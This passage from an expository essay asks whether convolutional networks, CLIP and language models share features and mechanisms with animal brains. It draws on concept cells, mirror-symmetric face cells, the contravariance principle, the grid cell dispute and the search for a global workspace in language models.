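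The larger difference is memory. The concept cells are in the medial temporal lobe, which people need to form new memories, and Quian Quiroga argues that the cells are building blocks of memory for facts and events. A person who meets two strangers together may remember them as a pair for years, but CLIP's vision network won't connect them after processing a photograph of the two together, because it handles each picture separately and its weights stay fixed after training.

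CLIP can also confuse a name with the thing it names. When Goh and colleagues put the word "iPod" on a picture of a meerkat several times, CLIP labelled it an iPod with 95.5 per cent confidence. A person would read the word and still see the meerkat. A network can therefore respond to both a word and an object while handling the two quite differently from a human brain. Of the three similarities, this one is the weakest evidence about whether networks and brains see in the same way, although it shows that a network can learn to group very different pictures by what they refer to.

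### Testing for the same circuit

A network unit and a neuron could respond to exactly the same things but produce their responses in different ways. High-low frequency detectors are a good case for checking this, because researchers already know how the network produces its response.

Let $F$ be the strength of fine patterns and $C$ the strength of coarse ones, on the left ($L$) or the right ($R$). Here are two simplified circuits that detect fine on the left and coarse on the right:

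$$r_{\text{inhibition}}=\max(0,\;F_L-C_L+C_R-F_R-1)$$

$$r_{\text{no inhibition}}=\max(0,\;F_L+C_R-1)$$

The circuit with inhibition is arranged like the one Schubert and colleagues found in InceptionV1's weights. The other circuit responds only when both of its preferred patterns are present at once.

| Left side | Right side | With inhibition | Without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Coarse | 1 | 1 |
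| Coarse | Fine | 0 | 0 |
| Fine | Fine | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | Coarse | 0 | 0 |
| Fine and coarse together | Coarse | 0 | 1 |

Only the picture in the last row would let an experimenter tell the circuits apart. If mouse neurons work like the network's units, adding a coarse pattern on the side with the fine texture should weaken their response, and silencing the cells that carry the coarse signal should restore it. If the circuit has no inhibition, neither change should affect the response.

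Neurons often respond less when any two patterns overlap, so the experiment needs a control. Researchers could check that adding a coarse pattern to a fine one weakens the response more than adding a second fine pattern of equal contrast does. They would also have to silence cells based on what those cells respond to, which is much harder than silencing every cell of one genetic type.

The wiring of the mouse cortex offers another test. In InceptionV1, the same two groups of units supply detectors for every angle. If the mouse circuit is similar, neurons whose receptive fields divide at different angles should share many of their inputs. The wiring data that Ding and colleagues analysed can't yet show whether they do. The data covered 19 neurons with 570 partners, all excitatory, so the analysis could not have found the inhibition that the network's circuit requires. A unit in a network can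 excite one unit and inhibit another, but the cortex has separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, so a mouse would need extra cells to form the same circuit. Ding and colleagues expect more complete maps to show how several inputs together produce a two-part receptive field.

Researchers could start with the easiest part of this work, which is giving both systems the same tests. They could make 20 varied images for each of InceptionV1's fifteen units, to see whether one side of the unit's receptive field tolerates shifts more than the other, and show the mice Schubert's artificial patterns, to measure the effect of frequency in the animal. To make a real prediction, they could then choose several network features that nobody has reported in an animal, write down in advance which brain area should contain each one and which images should drive it, and publish the failures along with the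 successes.

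## What shared features would show about intelligence in general

If mice turned out to have InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, with the same circuit behind them, that would be a fact about mice and one network. Getting from there to a fact about intelligence takes an argument with four premises:

1. Two systems with different materials and different histories have the same feature.
2. They both have it because they had to solve the same problem.
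3. Anything else that solved the problem well would need the feature too.
4. What holds for this problem also holds for other things that intelligent systems do.

The first three would tell us something about vision, and the fourth extends it to intelligence. Biologists already reason this way about fins. Cao and Yamins (2021) point out in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that fins evolved in several separate lineages and are alike in the ways that matter for swimming. Fins therefore tell us something about moving through water, whichever animal they come from.

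Networks and brains don't have entirely separate histories, because engineers took the convolutional design from Hubel and Wiesel's account of the cat's visual system. Cao and Yamins reply that the networks that best predicted neurons' responses came from people who wanted to win image contests and knew hardly any neuroscience, though they grant that earlier researchers who did know some had inspired the designs. This makes it unlikely that anyone tuned the networks to look like brains. But features that come with the design, such as larger receptive fields in later layers, still aren't independent evidence about intelligence in general.

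### Four things that could cause a likeness

The second premise is that the problem is the common cause, but there are other possible causes. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes any deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. An experimenter can change one of these and keep the other three the same.

| Possible cause | Experiment that isolates it | Evidence so far |
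|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Train different designs on the same pictures and task | Many designs share their most brain-like dimensions |
| Data | Train one design on different pictures | Some shared dimensions survive, in a preliminary test |
| Task | Keep the pictures and change the labels | Changes how networks respond to mirror-image faces |
| Learning rule | Train the same network on the same pictures and task by another method | Very little |

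Gabor filters illustrate why it matters whether a shared feature comes from the data or the task. Olshausen and Field's algorithm learned them without any recognition task, so they probably come from the data, and we can learn little from them about what it takes to recognise a cat.

The learning rule is the biggest gap. Nearly all the networks in this debate learned by backpropagation, and nobody knows what rule the cortex uses. Yamins and colleagues' 2014 search is a partial exception, because it found small networks that predicted responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex well without backpropagation.

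### Why some face cells ignore left and right

The best case for the argument concerns an odd property of cells in AL, one of several patches in the macaque's IT that respond to faces. A typical AL cell responds differently to a profile and a frontal view, but about equally to the left and right profiles. AL lies between the middle patches, whose cells prefer particular views of a head, and the foremost patch, AM, whose cells respond to a person's identity from almost any angle.

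Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, used networks to explain this. They propose that learning to recognise symmetric things makes a network's feature maps equivariant under reflection, so that mirroring the picture simply mirrors the map. A later unit that adds up the whole map then gives the same answer for both pictures. If $g$ mirrors an image or a map, $f$ produces the map and $h$ adds up its values,

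$$h(f(g(x)))=h(g(f(x)))=h(f(x))$$

The first step holds because the map is equivariant, and the second because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

Suppose a map with three positions detects noses in profile, whether they point left or right. A face looking left gives (5, 0, 0) and its mirror image gives (0, 0, 5), so both add up to 5. A frontal face has no nose in profile and gives 0. The sum is the same for both profiles but still depends on the view, as an AL cell's response does. If the map detected only noses pointing left, the mirror image would give 0 and the two sums would differ.

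In AlexNet, the change came where this account would predict. Farzmahdi and colleagues used an index that is high when a layer distinguishes between different views but not between mirror-image views. For faces, the index stayed below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and rose above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer, whose units take input from every position. There was no such jump in an untrained copy of the network.

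To find the cause, they trained four small networks of one design:

| Training pictures | Labels | Mirror-symmetric response to faces |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | Ten categories of symmetric things | Considerable |
| House numbers | Ten digits | Very low |
| House numbers, half of them mirrored | A mirrored 7 still counts as a 7 | Considerable |
| The same half-mirrored set | A mirrored 7 is a category of its own | Low |

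The networks in the last two rows were trained on the same pictures, so only the labels can explain the difference. None of the training sets was a set of faces, so it is hard to argue that the networks had just learned what faces look like. Most comparisons between networks and brains lack this kind of control.

Mirror-symmetric responses depend on the network's design as well as its task. Every convolutional network the researchers tested showed them most strongly around the layers that pool over positions, while a vision transformer didn't show them. Replacing AlexNet's first fully connected layer with a plain average over positions gave nearly the same result. The argument therefore applies to the brain only if cells there also pool over large areas, and cells in IT do have large receptive fields.

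When Farzmahdi and colleagues compared AlexNet with older recordings from monkeys, AL most resembled the first fully connected layer, where the index had risen sharply. Nearly all of the resemblance came from the part of that layer's activity that stays the same when an image is mirrored.

In the published reviews, one reviewer asked about an earlier finding that untrained networks already contain mirror-symmetric units. Farzmahdi and colleagues confirmed the finding, but found that the earlier test also accepted many units whose responses weren't symmetric. With a stricter test, the trained network had more than twice as many mirror-symmetric units as untrained networks. Another objection was that nobody had shown mirror symmetry to be necessary for recognising a face from any angle. Farzmahdi and colleagues concede this, since earlier models had gone straight from view-specific responses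 to view-independent ones.

They also agree that a network trained to identify faces did not develop responses like AL's. This is a problem for the account, because telling individuals apart is presumably a large part of what the face patches do. The task of recognising many kinds of symmetric object, of which faces are one, seems to explain the property.

The evidence for mirror-symmetric coding is weaker in people than in monkeys. According to *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses*, one study found it in one human face area but not in another, and other researchers suspect that simpler properties of the images produced the effect. Farzmahdi and colleagues equalised brightness and contrast in their pictures to rule out some of these properties.

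Their account also predicts that regions of IT that specialise in other objects should contain cells that respond alike to mirror images of, say, a chair, even if the monkey has never seen a chair. Physiologists can check this with the published pictures.

### Which level the likeness is at

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents information and what steps it takes. The implementational level covers its physical parts. For example, a shopkeeper and a cash register perform the same computation when they add prices. They use different algorithms, because the shopkeeper works in decimal and the cash register in binary, and they have different physical parts.

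For the face cells, the computation is recognising an object whichever way it faces. The proposed algorithm is to build maps that flip when the image is mirrored, then add them together. The network does this with arithmetic on a chip, while a brain would use synapses and perhaps the fibres that join its two halves.

Researchers chose the network's task to match the animal's, so a likeness at the computational level does not show convergence. Nobody expects the parts to be alike. The convergence claim is therefore about the algorithmic level, which includes both representations and the steps that produce them. Most of the evidence, such as predictivity scores, tuning curves and lists of nearest neighbours, compares only representations. The steps are known in detail for a few circuits in networks and hardly at all for the matching neurons.

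Neural networks can converge on similar algorithms even as their weights become less alike. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) cite experiments by Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks that began from different random starts. When the task was harder, the networks' activity changed over time in more similar ways, but their weights differed more. Someone who compared only the weights would have wrongly concluded that harder tasks make networks less alike overall.

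### Whether hard problems have few solutions

The third premise, that any good solution would need the feature, rests on what Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, so the more alike two successful systems are likely to be. For example, many networks can tell a square from a circle on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories. Cao and Yamins count task A as harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B. By definition, then, A has no more solutions than B, and they themselves call the principle a tautology.

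Even if a harder task has fewer solutions, those solutions aren't necessarily similar. Suppose a single whole-number setting between 1 and 100 determines how a system works. An easy task can be solved with any setting from 41 to 60, and a harder one only with 41 or 60. The harder task has two solutions instead of twenty, but those two are as far apart as any in the original set. Researchers have to find out case by case whether real tasks thin out their solutions like this or narrow them to one small region.

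Cao and Yamins don't claim that every task has a unique solution. They describe a case that would mislead a biologist, in which several solutions were possible but evolution happened to reach only one. All the descendants would share that solution, so it would look necessary even though it was an accident of ancestry. Artificial networks can help distinguish accident from necessity because they don't inherit the animals' genes. If networks keep arriving at the animals' solution, accident becomes a less plausible explanation. Otherwise, the animals may have that solution only because of their evolutionary history.

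Serre and Pavlick also point out that engineers increase a model's capacity by adding data and computing power, while evolution and development changed brains step by step from what was already there. They see no reason to expect these two processes to produce the same mechanism just because predictions keep improving.

Yamins and Nayebi have tried to state the principle mathematically. They call two layers weakly aligned if each unit in one layer equals a weighted sum of the other layer's units, plus a constant. Strong alignment requires the individual units to match, apart from their order and scale. They prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, and the task uses the units in between, the individual units must match as well.

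The reason is that units set negative totals to zero, which puts a bend in their response at a particular place. Let network A have two units with totals $u$ and $v$, and let B's units have the rotated totals $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $(v-u)/\sqrt2$. Before the negatives go, each pair is a weighted sum of the other. Now hold $v$ at 2 and raise $u$ from −1 to 1:

| $u$ | A's first unit | B's first unit | B's second unit |
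|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.12 | 0.71 |

B's outputs both change in a straight line, so any weighted sum of them does too, and its middle value must be halfway between the other two. For A's first unit, the halfway value would be 0.5, but the unit gives 0, so no weighted sum of B's units can match it. If later layers depend on the bend in A's unit, B must have a unit that bends in the same place.

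How much of a layer must match depends on the task. If a layer has $d$ units and any network of that design needs at least $m$ of them to do the task, then at least a fraction $m/d$ of the units match. For example, if the task needs 60 units in a layer of 100, at least 60 per cent match. A second group of theorems assumes only that the outputs agree. For networks without redundant units, agreement at the last layer implies agreement at the layer before it, and so on back towards the input, except for a set of weight settings so small that a random choice would almost never fall in it.

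Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. This conclusion covers only minimal solutions, and nobody has measured how close real networks or brains are to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that brains are close because spare neurons use energy. Training also doesn't choose weights at random, so it might favour the rare solutions that don't converge. They see no immediate reason why it would, but list both questions as future work.

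Chen and Bonner's results suggest that ordinary networks are some way from sharing the same features, because most of the dimensions they measured were specific to one network. However, how similar networks look depends on where in the network they are compared. Thobani and colleagues compared networks like AlexNet that had started from different random weights. Each layer's totals were very similar across networks, became less similar once negative totals were set to zero, and were similar again at the next layer's totals. Yamins and Nayebi interpret this as each layer discarding much of what is peculiar to one network and keeping what the task needs.

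Cao and Yamins conclude from the principle that neuroscientists should start with difficult, natural tasks, because a simplified task has so many solutions that a match means little. This advice is in tension with Bowers and colleagues' call for controlled experiments. It is also in tension with the experiment on mirrored house numbers, in which a small network and an easy task gave one of the clearest answers so far about cause. It seems better to use hard tasks to find similarities and simple tasks to explain them.

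### The dispute over grid cells

The argument is weaker for navigation. Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, fire when an animal is at any of many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. In 2018, researchers reported that networks trained to track position from speed and direction developed units with similar spatial patterns of activity. This seemed to be a second case of two systems arriving at the same solution.

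Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained thousands of these networks with different settings. Most learned to track their position, but few developed grid-like units. The result depended on how the network had to report its position. Networks trained to give coordinates didn't develop grids, but those trained to give the activity of simulated place cells, each of which fires around one spot, could develop them if the modellers also surrounded each spot with a ring of inhibition.

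A short calculation shows how much that ring can build in. Describe a place cell as a narrow bump of width $\sigma$ minus a broader one of width $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. The strength of a wave with wavelength $L$ in this pattern is proportional to

$$s(k)=e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}-e^{-k^2\sigma^2},\qquad k=2\pi/L$$

which is greatest when $L\approx5.3\,\sigma$. A network that does best by representing the strongest waves will then develop grids with about that spacing. With $\sigma$ at 10 centimetres the spacing is about 53 centimetres, and with $\sigma$ at 20 it is about 107. Without the ring, only the first term remains. It is greatest for an infinitely long wave, so no spacing stands out. In this simplified case, the grid's spacing is a number the modeller typed in.

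Ben Sorscher and colleagues, including Yamins and Nayebi, replied that their mathematical theory already specified which settings would produce grids, so the networks without grids were no surprise. The theory also explains the triangular layout, which nobody programmed in. When activity can't be negative, three waves at 60 degrees to one another do better than the alternatives.

This counters the complaint that the grids were a fluke, but it changes the explanation, because the need to track position produces grids only when combined with a particular code for position. The theory therefore explains real grid cells only if the brain uses a code like that, which Schaeffer and colleagues doubt. Yamins and Nayebi still list navigation among the areas where networks trained on a task have modelled the brain well.

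Both results depended on modellers' choices, since Farzmahdi's networks needed pooling and the navigation networks needed the ring. Unlike the ring, pooling had independent support, because physiologists had measured large receptive fields in inferotemporal cortex (IT) without relying on any network. Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment also suggests that researchers should routinely vary every choice that seems unimportant before attributing a result to the task.

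### Filters, wings and feathers

If brains and artificial networks share features because those features are useful for solving the problem of vision, copying them from brains should improve the networks. Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues (2020) tested this by replacing the first stage of several image networks with a model of V1. The model had fixed Gabor filters matched to physiologists' measurements, simple and complex cells, and random noise like that of neurons. The modified networks were more accurate on blurred or otherwise damaged pictures and on pictures with tiny changes designed to fool them, but somewhat less accurate on clean photographs. Part of the improvement came from the noise rather than the filters.

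That gain is real but modest, and ordinary training produces similar filters anyway. Convolution is a much larger contribution from neuroscience. But vision transformers recognise photographs very well without it, which suggests that it is one of several good solutions.

Marr argued that studying feathers alone would never explain how birds fly, because one needs aerodynamics to understand what feathers and wings are for. This is almost the opposite of the common reply that aeroplanes fly without feathers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* also discusses the history of flight. Engineers built aeroplanes by trial and error and by watching birds. Their machines prompted a theory of flight, which then helped improve the machines and explained how birds fly. Steam engines likewise came before thermodynamics.

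The comparison with flight expresses a reasonable hope, and it correctly locates the similarity in shared principles rather than shared parts. It describes current knowledge less well. Aerodynamicists know that lift depends on a wing's shape and hardly at all on whether it has feathers. No theory of vision can yet predict whether a curve detector is essential, like the wing's shape, or incidental, like the feathers. For now, researchers have to change one thing at a time and see which features still appear.

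### From seeing to thinking

Vision is an unusually good place to look for convergence, because animals and networks receive much the same kind of input and physiologists have spent decades describing the cells. The fourth premise is that what holds for vision also holds for other abilities, and the evidence for this is newer and weaker.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a structure in language models that resembles a global workspace. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the mind contains many specialised processes working in parallel, and that a small amount of information at a time gains access to a shared workspace, where all the processes can use it. Some neuroscientists think this sharing is what makes information conscious in people. A similar structure in a language model would be a similarity in how the whole system is organised, which bears much more directly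 on intelligence in general than a shared edge filter does.

The claim has critics, and the four premises show where it is most open to criticism. A transformer's layers share one residual stream, so some broadcasting comes with the design. It would be more informative to find that only limited information is broadcast and that many later components depend on it, because the design requires neither. Unlike in the vision case, the histories of the two systems are also not independent, because language models learn from text that people wrote and may have picked up traces of how human thought is organised. To separate these causes, researchers could look for the same structure in models with a different design, or in models that never saw human language. None of this would settle whether a model is conscious, since people disagree about whether a workspace is enough for consciousness.

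Yamins and Nayebi's theorems imply that individual units should match across models inside a transformer's attention and feed-forward parts, but not in the residual stream, where each unit in one model need only be a weighted sum of units in the other. Two models could therefore share a workspace there without sharing a natural way to divide its contents into separate items.

Accurate predictions of behaviour can mislead, just as accurate predictions of neural activity do in vision. Serre and Pavlick discuss Centaur, a language model that other researchers adapted to predict people's choices in many kinds of psychology experiment. It predicted them better than older cognitive models did, but critics found that it sometimes did well even without the task description. It was relying on patterns in the sequence of choices, which can't be how people decide. Serre and Pavlick still think that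 a mechanism found in a language model can be useful even if the brain works differently, because it gives researchers something specific to test. For example, adding one fixed direction to a model's activity can make it answer "good" with "bad", and adding another can make it answer with "bueno". If people store such relations similarly, recordings of brain activity should show the same shift from word to word.

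*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* likewise treats a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the world outside it, because the model may have fitted its data using a different mechanism from the one that produced the data. Confirming the hypothesis takes evidence from outside the model, such as a new dataset or an experiment on the animal.

The most general result may be a theory of how training shapes a network, rather than a shared feature. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that researchers are beginning to assemble such a theory, a "learning mechanics". Its evidence includes simplified networks whose learning can be solved exactly, simple laws relating performance to network size and amount of data, and behavior that recurs across very different systems. Researchers can write down every rule of training and measure every weight,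 so on this view the obstacle is complexity. The theory would describe averages over a whole network, as the gas laws do for a gas, and leave individual circuits to mechanistic interpretability. The paper compares learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

A theory like that could apply well beyond vision, because the same training methods produce networks that see, write and play games. It might explain why networks tend to learn simple features before complicated ones, or predict how much data a skill needs. Those questions apply to any system that learns. The theory wouldn't explain specifics such as what a face cell does.

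Its weak point as a theory of intelligence is the learning rule, because the equations describe small steps down a gradient and brains may learn in some other way. The paper says only that the principles "may also shed light on our own biological intelligence". To find out which principles do, researchers could train the same networks with rules that neuroscientists consider plausible for synapses and see which laws still hold.
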